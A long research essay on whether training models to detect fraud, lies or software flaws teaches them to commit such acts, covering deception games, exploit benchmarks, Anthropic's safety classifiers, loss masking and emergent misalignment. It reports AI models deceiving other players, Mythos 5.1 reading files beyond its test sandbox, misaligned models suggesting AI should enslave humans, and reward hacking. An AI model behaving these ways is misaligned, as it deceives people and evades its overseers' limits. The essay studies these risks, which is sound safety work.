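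But what counts as a fault depends on what the work is for. If a fake invoice misspells the supplier's name, an auditor treats the misspelling as evidence of fraud, while the fraudster sees it as a mistake. A model that has learned to notice such misspellings can leave them out when someone asks for a better fake. Chen and colleagues' models did something quite similar with slips in their algebra. Both knowledge of the signs of fraud and the habit of checking a draft can carry over from detecting fakes to producing them.

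The writer cannot leave out the new bank account, however, because the fraud depends on it. From knowing that auditors look for changed account details, the writer learns at most that the invoice needs a cover story. Inventing a good one is a separate skill that the detector's training never rewarded.

The labels also differ. Chen and colleagues' models learned whether their own attempts had succeeded, whereas a fraud detector usually learns whether somebody else's transaction was fraudulent, which is little evidence of whether the fraud worked. Frauds that nobody noticed are either missing from a bank's records or labelled as honest, so the training data are worst for learning what goes unnoticed, which is what a fraudster would most like to know.

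Some critic models do train on faults that are easy to miss. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a model that looks for the first wrong step in a solution. They made its training data by having a large model criticise each step, then criticise it again from another angle. The data included 4,100 criticisms of wrong steps. In 565 of these cases, the first attempt had accepted the step and only the second caught the error. A model trained on those cases might know something about errors that a quick check misses. The researchers used their model to judge solutions and to help another model repair them.

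A detector can also score well while learning little that would help a model produce the work itself. *TraceForge* (2026) first used a critic smaller than the generator and trained it to tell genuine reasoning from the generator's imitations. Within a few hundred steps, the critic had found shortcuts. It did well on pairs it had never seen, but the generator could learn nothing from it. If a fraud detector relies on such shortcuts, a model built on the same weights would not gain much skill at fraud from them.

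### Good producers that judge badly

Much of the evidence that judging and producing are separate skills concerns models that produce well and judge poorly. In 2023, West and colleagues called this the generative AI paradox, reporting that models could match or beat people at producing text and images but did worse than people at answering questions about the same kind of material. People usually need to understand good work before they can make it, but a language model learns to write by predicting text, and that training doesn't require it to assess what it writes.

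*LLaVA-Critic-R1* reports a more recent measurement. The model answered each question 128 times, then chose one answer by comparing them in pairs. On MathVision, a benchmark of mathematics problems with pictures, at least one of the 128 answers was right for 97.7% of questions. The chosen answer was right for only 44.1%, compared with 30.6% when the model answered once. Some of the right answers were presumably lucky guesses, so the true gap is smaller, but the model was clearly much better at producing a right answer in 128 attempts than at recognising it.

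Training a model to solve problems can make it worse at judging. ThinkLite-VL started from the same base model and was trained only on solving problems. It answered more questions correctly than the base model but scored 57.2 on judging, compared with the base model's 61.3. Vision-R1, another model trained to solve problems, scored 32.3 on judging.

None of this contradicts the finding that training a model to judge work can make it better at producing that work. But it limits what a detection test can reveal, because a model that is poor at detecting scams may still be excellent at writing them.

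### Lying and catching lies in the same model

Social deduction games offer a more direct test, because some players must deceive while the others try to detect the deception, and the same language model can play either side. In Mafia, Werewolf and Among Us, a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and must persuade the others that they don't.

An early result suggests that the two skills develop together. Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and similar models could both understand false beliefs and induce them in others, while earlier models could do neither. But the newer models were also better at almost everything else.

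Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) ran 2,054 games of *Among Us* with 18 models, with two impostors against five crewmates in each game. They gave each model a chess-style rating in each role. Models trained to reason at length were much better impostors than the others, but no better as crewmates. This would suggest that progress in AI improves lying more than detection.

However, an impostor can win without fooling anyone, for instance by killing quickly. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) tested 21 models in more than 8,700 games and asked the players at fixed points whom they suspected. A model's rating as a crewmate correlated strongly with its skill at detection (0.81), but its rating as an impostor correlated only weakly with its skill at deception (0.22). Among openly available models, detection improved with size and deception did not, the reverse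 of the earlier pattern. But the models had little success at deceiving overall, so there was little difference in deception for size to explain.

Mirakhor also found that models that were better at detection tended to survive less well as impostors, with a correlation of −0.62. But each model played against copies of itself, so an impostor that was good at detection faced a crew that was equally good at it. The correlation therefore doesn't show that good detectors are bad liars.

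Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, separated the skills more carefully. Their version of Mafia comes down to a liar, a detective who knows who the liar is, and a villager who must decide which of them to believe. They model the liar's chance of winning, p, as

logit(p) = v × (m − d)

where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), m is the liar's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth and v is the villager's skill at detection. If v is 0, the villager's vote is a coin toss. If the detective is one unit better than the liar, the liar wins 27% of games when v is 1 and 12% when v is 2.

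Ten models each played the liar and the villager against the same sets of opponents. Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 Mini were about equally good at lying, winning 178 and 177 of 500 games as the liar. As the villager, Claude Sonnet 4 had the worst result of the ten, with 272 wins, and Grok 3 Mini had the best, with 418. A model's skill at lying can therefore differ greatly from its skill as the villager.

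Across all ten models, wins as the liar and wins as the villager have a correlation of about 0.63. With so few models, the true correlation could be anything from almost zero to 0.9. The measured correlation drops to 0.53 without the three small open models, which did poorly in both roles. General ability could easily explain a correlation of this size.

Measuring lies one statement at a time also has problems. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had models play Werewolf and asked each speaker to say privately whether its statement was deceptive. Ordinary villagers, who had no secret role to protect, labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive. Across all players, about 69% of statements were labelled deceptive, so a player who flagged every statement would have been right 69% of the time. When the models flagged a statement, they were right 71% to 73% of the time.

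These games assign a model the role of liar, so they measure how well it deceives and give little evidence of how inclined it is to do so. *Four Bridges* (2026) instead measured how often an agent deceived the others when it knew which room was deadly. The rate ranged from 6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Rates also varied widely among models from the same company, so the inclination to deceive seems to depend on the details of each model's training.

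No published study seems to have trained a language model only to catch lies and then measured how well it lies. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) describes an agent that plays only the honest side in the game Avalon and won 67% of its games against novice human players. A separate probability calculation does much of the agent's detecting, so the language model's weights need not contain the skill. The paper also explains that the agent can't yet lie well because lying requires it to work out what other players believe about it, whereas detection requires it to work out their roles.

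Detectors that learn to reason about deception may be more worrying than those that learn only to label it. *AVCORP* (2026) is a collection of labelled deception tactics for training detectors, with written reasoning about what players believe about one another's beliefs. A model that learned to reproduce this reasoning would practise much of what lying requires. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the full collection and another on the labels alone, then have both play the liar. If detection training teaches lying, the copy that learned the reasoning should improve more at lying.

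## In computer security, do finding a flaw and exploiting it come together?

Detecting wrongdoing and committing it are easiest to compare in computer security, because researchers can score both on the same piece of software and run the software to see whether an attack works. In other fields, they may have to judge how persuasive a lie was or guess whether a molecule is toxic.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. An exploit is the input or series of actions that uses it, and a patch is a change to the program that removes it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Lunary, a platform for software developers that let one customer delete another's project because the code never checked whose project it was. Someone who notices the missing check while reading the code has found the vulnerability, logging in and deleting a stranger's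 project exploits it, and adding the check patches it.

A bank's fraud detector learns from frauds that thieves have already committed, whereas a model that looks for vulnerabilities searches for weaknesses that perhaps nobody has exploited. Finding one is similar to Schneier's example of walking into a shop and noticing how one might shoplift. If learning to detect wrongdoing helps a model commit it in any field, it should do so in computer security.

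The work needed to exploit a flaw after finding it varies greatly. Anyone who knew about the missing check at Lunary could exploit it with little more than an account and the project's identifying number. A mistake in how a web browser handles memory, however, may at first only crash the browser. To take control of the computer, an attacker has to turn that crash into a reliable attack and then get past several defences built to prevent it.

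### Which task is hardest?

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark from 25 real systems and 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485. They tested eight agents, each a language model plus software that lets it read files and run commands. They scored three tasks:

- Detect: the agent gets the code and a running copy of the system, with no clues, and must produce a working exploit for any vulnerability in it. The attack counts if it succeeds on the current version and fails on a patched one, which also shows which vulnerability it used.
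- Exploit: the agent gets a full report of one vulnerability and must carry out a specified attack with it.
- Patch: the agent gets details of one vulnerability and must change the code so that the attack fails and everything else still works.

The best agent succeeded on 5 of the 40 Detect tasks (12.5%). Scores ranged from 32.5% to 67.5% on Exploit and from 35% to 90% on Patch. These models date from early 2025, and today's are far stronger, but the pattern is still informative. Detect and Exploit both require a working attack, so agents did much worse on Detect mostly because they didn't know where to look. When the researchers told agents only the general category of weakness, their total bounties on Detect rose from $9,700 to $18,705.

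The software around the model also affected its scores. OpenAI's o3 patched 90% of the vulnerabilities in the company's own coding tool and 35% in a simpler agent that the researchers had written. Its exploit score differed much less, at 47.5% in OpenAI's tool and 37.5% in the simpler agent. In OpenAI's tool, o3 also refused 14.1% of the time, so its scores there partly reflect its tendency to refuse as well as its capability.

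EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec, covers smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain. Here Detect requires an audit report but no attack, and a language model compares the report with the flaws that human auditors had found. In Exploit, the agent must drain money from contracts on a private test blockchain. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on Exploit, while GPT-5, about six months older, scored 33.3%. The best Detect score was 45.6%, and OpenAI and its partners concluded that finding flaws was the main bottleneck.

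OpenAI suggests that agents do better at exploiting because the goal is explicit and they keep trying until the money is gone, while in Detect they sometimes report one problem and stop. Hints raised one agent's Exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%, so on these contracts an agent that knew where to look could nearly always exploit the flaw.

However, the Exploit tasks cover only a small, selected subset of the vulnerabilities in the Detect tasks, so the 71.0% and 45.6% figures were measured on different sets of problems. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, also reviewed the benchmark and found at least four "high severity" vulnerabilities that nobody could exploit in practice. An agent could earn full credit on Detect for reporting one of these.

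Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, reached the opposite conclusion, that exploiting a flaw is harder than finding it. They collected 22 real thefts from smart contracts, all too recent to be in the training data of the models they tested. Eight agents found between 30% and 65% of the underlying flaws. Five agents then had six hours per theft to reproduce it on a private copy of the blockchain, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents mostly read code and looked up account data without settling on a plan. In other attempts, they gave up after repeated failures or could not combine the steps of an attack that involved several contracts.

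A newer model was soon able to exploit real contracts. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at security work. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, tested it on 12 smart contracts whose exploits became public after its training data ended. With up to eight tries at each, the model found and exploited the flaws in all 12 and took $35 million in simulation. These were not the contracts from the earlier test, and some may have been easier.

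So the hardest task depends on the flaw and the target. Finding a flaw is the hard part when it follows a familiar pattern, as many in EVMbench do, but exploiting it is harder when the target is complicated or well defended. Patching is usually easy for a model that knows what is broken. GPT-5.2, for example, patched 90.2% of EVMbench's flaws when told which mechanism was at fault.

### Does skill at one predict skill at the other?

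Peng and colleagues also reran the original EVMbench tasks with more models. The table shows some of their results, as percentages of the available points.

| Model | Detect | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.0 | 32.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.8 | 36.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2 | 61.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (medium effort) | 21.7 | 49.7 |
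| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.7 | 45.8 |

Across the 15 set-ups with scores on both Detect and Exploit, the rank correlation between the two is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, came last of 26 set-ups on Detect but tied for fourth of 15 on Exploit. Its successor found twice as many flaws but was worse at exploiting them.

Part of this is noise, because most set-ups had a single run and the Exploit score is based on only 24 vulnerabilities. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5% on Exploit at low reasoning effort, 16.7% at medium, 23.6% at high and 29.2% at the highest setting. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model may overthink simple attacks, but chance seems at least as likely. Random error of this size pulls any correlation towards zero.

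Anthropic's tests of newer models show the same separation with much more data. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, compares that model with two earlier ones on open-source programs. Each model had roughly 830 starting points from which to find a flaw and take the attack as far as it could. Grades ranged from crashing the program to taking control of what it did next. In a second test, the models started from known crashes in the Firefox browser and tried to build complete exploits.

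| Model | Trials that found a flaw | Attacks with the top grade | Firefox trials with a full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

The three models are about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 took over about four times as many programs as Opus 5. The researchers chose starting points where a crash was already known to be possible, which may have made finding flaws too easy to separate strong models. Even so, a reader could not tell from the flaw-finding results alone which model was the most dangerous.

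One model has also found flaws that it could almost never exploit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that runs the code in web pages, but managed to exploit them only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment.

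An attacker can exploit a flaw without having found it, because somebody else can supply that knowledge. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 vulnerabilities in widely used software, agents receive the flaw and an input that triggers it. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview got in 226 times, but used the flaw it had been given in only 157 of these attacks and another route in the other 69.

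### Why a correlation would prove little

Suppose the results had come out the other way, and the best models at finding flaws were also the best at exploiting them. This still wouldn't show that one skill had taught the other. Let g stand for a model's general coding skill, f for whatever else helps it find flaws and e for whatever else helps it exploit them, and assume that the three vary independently:

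finding = g + f

exploiting = g + e

If the variance of g across models is four times that of f or e, the correlation between finding and exploiting is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Even then, training that raised only f would not improve exploiting. In a group of models with nearly equal g, the correlation would be close to zero. The models that Peng and colleagues tested on both tasks all came out within five months of one another, so their g may be nearly equal.

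A near-zero correlation between finding and exploiting flaws is still weak evidence against strong transfer. If whatever made one model better at finding flaws also made it much better at exploiting them, the scores should have shown some sign of this, even among similar models. But a model may be better at finding flaws for reasons that have little to do with training on examples of them, such as persistence in reading a large codebase. None of these benchmarks compares a model trained to find flaws with a copy of the same model trained on something else.

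### Where the offensive skill came from

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously, and add that the same improvements made the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. OpenAI likewise links the need to measure such risks to agents' progress at reading, writing and running code, though it doesn't say how it trained its own models for security tasks.

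The word "explicitly" doesn't rule out indirect training. Training a model to program almost certainly involves debugging, and some of the bugs will be security flaws. The company hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without such examples, so its statement describes what it intended but doesn't establish what caused the skill.

Still, a general improvement could easily produce a jump as sudden as the one from two exploits to 181. Suppose finding a flaw takes 3 correct steps in a row, and exploiting it takes 20. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will find the flaw in 51% of attempts and exploit it in about 1%. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it will find the flaw in 86% of attempts and exploit it in 36%. These numbers are invented, and real agents can correct their mistakes, but the example shows how a model could go from only finding flaws to also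 exploiting them without any training on either task.

ExploitBench breaks an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine into 16 capabilities that a program can check. Cheng and colleagues found that every model they tested could trigger the 41 vulnerabilities it was given, but models before Opus 4.6 got no further. Mythos Preview achieved full control in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model they tested achieved it in any. Epoch AI, a research group, compared about fifteen security benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits.

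All these scores measure capability, because the testers told the models to attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, reports that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it network access. Propensity is harder to observe, though testing occasionally reveals signs of it. Anthropic reports that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. The company rated the incident as low severity. Whether training on insecure code makes such behaviour more likely is a separate question.

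### Giving the skill to defenders first

If exploitation skill comes with general coding ability, a company can't prevent it by leaving vulnerability detection out of the training, and can only limit who uses it. Anthropic initially offered Mythos Preview to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before similar models became common. SC Media reports that about 200 organisations were included. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models this capable to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

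Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold the same underlying model in two forms. Fable is open to everyone, but safety classifiers screen how people use it. Mythos has looser restrictions and goes only to vetted users. For Fable 5.1, a small probe first checks the model's internal activations for anything related to security, and a separate language model then helps decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the classifiers intervened so consistently in its security tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

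The company has relaxed its restrictions on finding flaws. The first version, Fable 5, blocked users from finding vulnerabilities as well as exploiting them, The Hacker News (2026) reported. By September, Fable 5.1 would look for flaws in source code, which is what programmers write, for any user. It still refused to look for them in compiled programs, the form in which most people receive software, on the grounds that attackers do this more often.

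This rule treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separable, which the test results largely support. It also uses access to the source code as a clue to who is asking, since a company's own programmers have it and outsiders usually don't. This clue doesn't help with open-source software, because anyone can read the code. A criminal could use Fable to find a flaw in an open-source program and then exploit it by hand or with a different model. Anthropic presumably expects that programmers who use Fable to find and fix flaws will outnumber the criminals.

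Defenders can apply for vetting to do work that the classifiers block. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says organisations can request Mythos through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's safeguards also include trusted access to advanced capabilities. When it announced EVMbench, OpenAI was expanding a private trial of Aardvark, its agent for security research. It also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work. Vetting can confirm that applicants have a legitimate job in security, but a few professional incident responders have run ransomware attacks.

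### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, contained a pair of vulnerabilities for more than a decade that became known as PHP2Shell. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying PHP bugs in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, working with AI, developed exploits that could have affected more than two-thirds of the web, and told the foundation that maintains PHP.

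According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI said advanced AI had found the problem before attackers did. But according to Whittaker, people had already noticed the bugs, and the AI-assisted team made the crucial advance in exploiting them.

PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October. Speed mattered because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) had reported in June that Mythos Preview could turn newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours instead of weeks. An attacker with such a model doesn't need to be able to find flaws, because defenders announce them.

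Word of the flaws got out early. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies recorded attempts to exploit them before the fixes were available. Website operators around the world then rushed to install the patches, according to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026). By 30 October, they had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, according to Whittaker.

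It is hard to know how much credit belongs to fast patching and how much to attackers who couldn't build reliable exploits in time. The two-year delay happened because the people who looked at the bugs in 2024 could detect them but not exploit them, so they misjudged how serious they were. OpenZeppelin found the opposite mistake in EVMbench, which listed as severe some flaws that no attacker could exploit. In both cases, people better at exploiting flaws would also have been better at detecting which ones were serious. If someone had demonstrated a working attack on PHP in 2024, its maintainers would probably have fixed the flaws before AI models could help anyone exploit them.

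## Does reading about wrongdoing make a model more likely to do it?

Training a detector of insecure code or scam emails requires examples of them, and a language model learns to write by predicting examples. A developer who collects 100,000 scam emails to train a detector might therefore end up with a model that writes scam emails. Whether that happens depends largely on which words the training loss includes.

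### Two losses for the same email

Take a training example that consists of a scam email of 200 tokens followed by the one-token verdict "fraud". In pretraining, the model predicts every token from the ones before it, and the loss adds up over the whole example:

full-text loss = −Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th token, and p is the probability that the model gave it. Someone training a detector usually counts only the last token:

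verdict-only loss = −ln p(verdict | email)

Suppose the model gives each token of the email a probability of 0.2 and the verdict a probability of 0.6. The email then contributes 322 to the full-text loss and the verdict contributes 0.51, so more than 99.8% of the loss comes from failing to predict the email. The verdict-only loss is 0.51. The model still reads the email, and training still changes the weights that process it, but the verdict-only loss doesn't depend on how likely the model is to write such an email.

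Most detector training computes the loss only on the verdict. A classifier such as HaloGuard outputs only a label, so there is nothing else to compute the loss on. When developers fine-tune a chat model to write verdicts, they put the suspect text in the user's message and normally compute the loss only on the reply. Including the message would train the model mostly to predict emails. Critique training also left the flawed answers out of the loss.

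GeDi is one exception, because it can classify text only if its model has learned to write under both labels. Detectors that reason before giving a verdict, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also learn to write the reasoning, which may quote or paraphrase the harmful text. And any detector built from a language model starts with weights already trained with the full-text loss on any scams in the pretraining data.

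### Keeping toxic text in view but out of the loss

Many developers filter toxic text out of their pretraining data so that the model won't learn to write it. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues reported a cost of doing this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*: a model that has seen less toxic text is worse at recognising it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, looked for a way to keep the recognition without the writing. Their method, called SLUNG, leaves the toxic text in the training data and changes the loss one token at a time:

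L = −Σ [ (1 − rᵢ) ln pᵢ + rᵢ fᵢ ]

In this formula, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and rᵢ is 1 if a separate classifier marked that token as risky and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried two choices for fᵢ. The first sets it to 0, which masks the token, so the model isn't trained to predict it. The second sets it to ln(1 − pᵢ), which adds a penalty that rises with the token's probability. A risky token with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3.

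For the scam email, this formula gives the full-text loss if no token is marked as risky, and the verdict-only loss if every token except the verdict is masked. SLUNG falls between the two. The model still learns to predict harmless words that follow toxic ones, such as a calm reply to an insult, and partly understanding the insult makes the reply easier to predict.

The researchers tested this on OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, whose makers had filtered its training data for toxicity. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit documents that had failed the filter. They trained one copy of the model on these documents with the ordinary full-text loss, and others with one of the two versions of SLUNG. They trained another copy on only the harmless sentences from the same documents, to check whether any Reddit text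 would have the same effect.

They measured how toxic each model's writing was by giving it the openings of 2,000 passages and scoring its continuations. To measure recognition of toxic text, they fitted a linear classifier to the numbers each model computed while processing online comments, and checked how well the classifier separated toxic comments from harmless ones.

Ordinary training on the toxic documents produced significantly more toxic writing than any other method. Both versions of SLUNG avoided this, and both recognised toxic comments better than ordinary training did. The copy trained only on harmless Reddit sentences got no better at recognising them, so the toxic text must have helped. The differences remained after the models were trained to follow instructions.

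In a shorter run of a billion tokens, Wang and colleagues raised the amount of toxic text in steps to 320 million tokens. The masked model's writing became more toxic as the amount grew, though much less than under ordinary training. Their summary, that the model gets better at recognising toxic text with no increase in toxic writing, is therefore only approximately right.

In a second experiment, which shows the separation more clearly, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and marked only the authors' names as risky. They then asked the models questions about those authors.

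| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Full-text loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| SLUNG, names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| SLUNG, names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model's figure for names is high because it copies them from the questions. The masked model was not penalized for writing names, but it mostly wrote "he" or "she" instead. It still learned most of the facts that the fully trained model learned.

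These experiments measure propensity, because nobody tried to make the models write toxic text or names. Wang and colleagues aim for a model that is unable to generate risky text, but they leave whether it would resist deliberate attempts to later work. Someone with the weights could fine-tune the masked model on a small amount of toxic text, and its better understanding of toxicity might make it learn faster. The results show that a model can become better at recognising something without becoming much more likely to write it. However, SLUNG's loss is computed on far more words than a typical detector's.

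### Code with a warning label

Many training texts show a bad example to warn against it. Security tutorials, for instance, print vulnerable code under headings like "Don't use this code." A person takes the heading as a reason to write something else, but the full-text loss trains the model to predict the heading and the code alike.

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on several datasets that each mixed text about insecure code with ordinary clean code. Enkhbayar then gave the models programming tasks that were easy to do insecurely, such as database queries and logins, and counted how often their answers contained a vulnerability.

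| Training text | Answers with insecure code |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |
| Passing mentions, as in news and fiction about hacking | 23.3% |
| Descriptions of vulnerabilities in prose | 33.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Insecure code with no warning | 83.3% |

The model clearly learned to write the code despite the warnings, but the warnings may still have had some effect. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/30, so each one apparently comes from about 30 answers. If so, 23 answers were insecure with the warnings and 25 without them, and the true effect of the warnings could be anything from a reduction of 27 percentage points to an increase of 14. The doubling from prose descriptions is even weaker evidence, since a change from 5 answers to 10 could easily be chance.

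Other limits are that the paper has a single author, covers only code and uses no model with more than 3 billion parameters. The paper also doesn't explain why a later test of whether instructions can change the behaviour starts from a rate of 7%, far below 76.7%.

All the answers from the model trained on labelled code also included the warning "DO NOT USE", usually above insecure code. The model learned to write both because the full-text loss trained it to predict the warning as well as the code. A programmer who received such an answer would at least know that something was wrong with it.

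Enkhbayar concludes that developers should treat negative examples as positive ones. That seems right for any text a model learns to predict, and it is a good reason not to assume that labels make malware safe to add to pretraining data. But the experiment included no models that read the insecure code and learned to write only the warning, as a detector would, so it provides little evidence about detectors trained on verdicts.

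### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

Enkhbayar's models became more likely to do the specific thing they had read about. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that a model can also become inclined toward a much wider range of wrongdoing. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

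The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored the answers, and about 20% counted as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion to hire a hitman to deal with an annoying husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

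Training on insecure code made models more likely to give harmful answers when nobody had asked for harm. The models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so the training hadn't simply removed their safeguards.

Three control experiments help to identify the cause:

- Models trained on secure code answered the eight questions normally, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect.
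- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but they did not become misaligned more broadly.
- Models trained on the same insecure code, in conversations where the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason such as a class on security, also showed no similar misalignment.

The control with a legitimate request is the most informative, because its loss is computed on the same insecure code, token for token, that made the other models misaligned. Only the request differs, and Betley and colleagues infer that what matters is the intent implied by the assistant's behaviour. An assistant behaves like a saboteur when it slips a flaw into an unsuspecting user's code, but not when it writes the same flaw because a teacher asked for it.

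#### Why a request can change what a model learns

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that also follows from the loss. Suppose a model gives a certain insecure line a probability p of 0.02 after an ordinary request and 0.50 after a request for insecure code. The loss on that line is 3.9 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. A training step pushes up the line's score in proportion to 1 − p, much as in the payment scorer, so the push is 0.98 in the first case and 0.50 in the second. The more probable the line already is, the less the model has to change to predict it. One way for a model to give sabotage a higher probability after ordinary requests is to become more malicious in general, which it doesn't need to do when the request asks for the flaw.

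Their method uses this effect deliberately, by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and removing it afterwards. In a harmless example, they trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, always with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the model answered in English but often still used capital letters. When they trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

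The models still wrote insecure code even without the instruction, and Tan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the control models trained with a legitimate request. This fits the warning-label experiment. Changing the words around a bad example can change what a model infers about how an assistant behaves in general, but a model that learns to predict insecure code still learns to write it.

The inference about intent can also be wrong. Tan and colleagues trained models on harmless answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models also became somewhat misaligned. Perhaps the model treats any odd assistant as a bad one. If so, keeping wrongdoing out of the training data would not be enough to prevent misalignment.

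#### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Later work found some misalignment even in models trained on the control data, where the request was legitimate. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and got almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they wrapped each question in text like the training requests, saying that the user was preparing class materials and had a legitimate purpose, the share of misaligned answers rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping, so the wrapping alone didn't cause the increase. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3%.

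Mixing bad examples with good ones can hide misalignment in the same way. Betley and colleagues cite a finding that at least 75% of the examples must be insecure code before emergent misalignment appears. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, and on the usual questions their GPT-4o models looked well behaved even when 90% of the data was insecure. But when they told a model trained on 20% insecure code to format its answers as Python code, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned. How much bad data seems safe therefore depends on how thoroughly someone tests the model.

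In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The effect is also far from universal. Betley and colleagues report that it is stronger in larger and more capable models and almost absent in GPT-4o-mini. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports consistent misalignment in only two of the 12 open models tested. In a separate study of open models, the rate of misalignment was well under 1%, but models trained on the version with a legitimate request still did significantly worse than models without that training.

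All of these models learned to write the harmful material. When a detector learns from the same insecure code, the code is in the user's message and the assistant says that it is insecure. These examples show an assistant helping somebody avoid harm. If models do learn from the intent behind the assistant's behaviour, that is a reason to expect no emergent misalignment from verdict-only training, but none of these studies tested it.

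### Text about how AI systems behave

A model can also read about wrongdoing without seeing any example of it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested the effect of this at Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a test so that it always passes. They generated two large collections of documents that discussed reward hacking at length without demonstrating it. One collection said that Anthropic's model Claude often hacks its rewards, and the other said that it never does.

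The researchers continued pretraining several models on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking was 4.7% before this training, 9.1% after training on the documents saying that Claude cheats, and 3.5% after training on the documents saying that it doesn't. In a version of Claude Haiku, the corresponding rates were 4.1%, 7.2%, and 2.9%.

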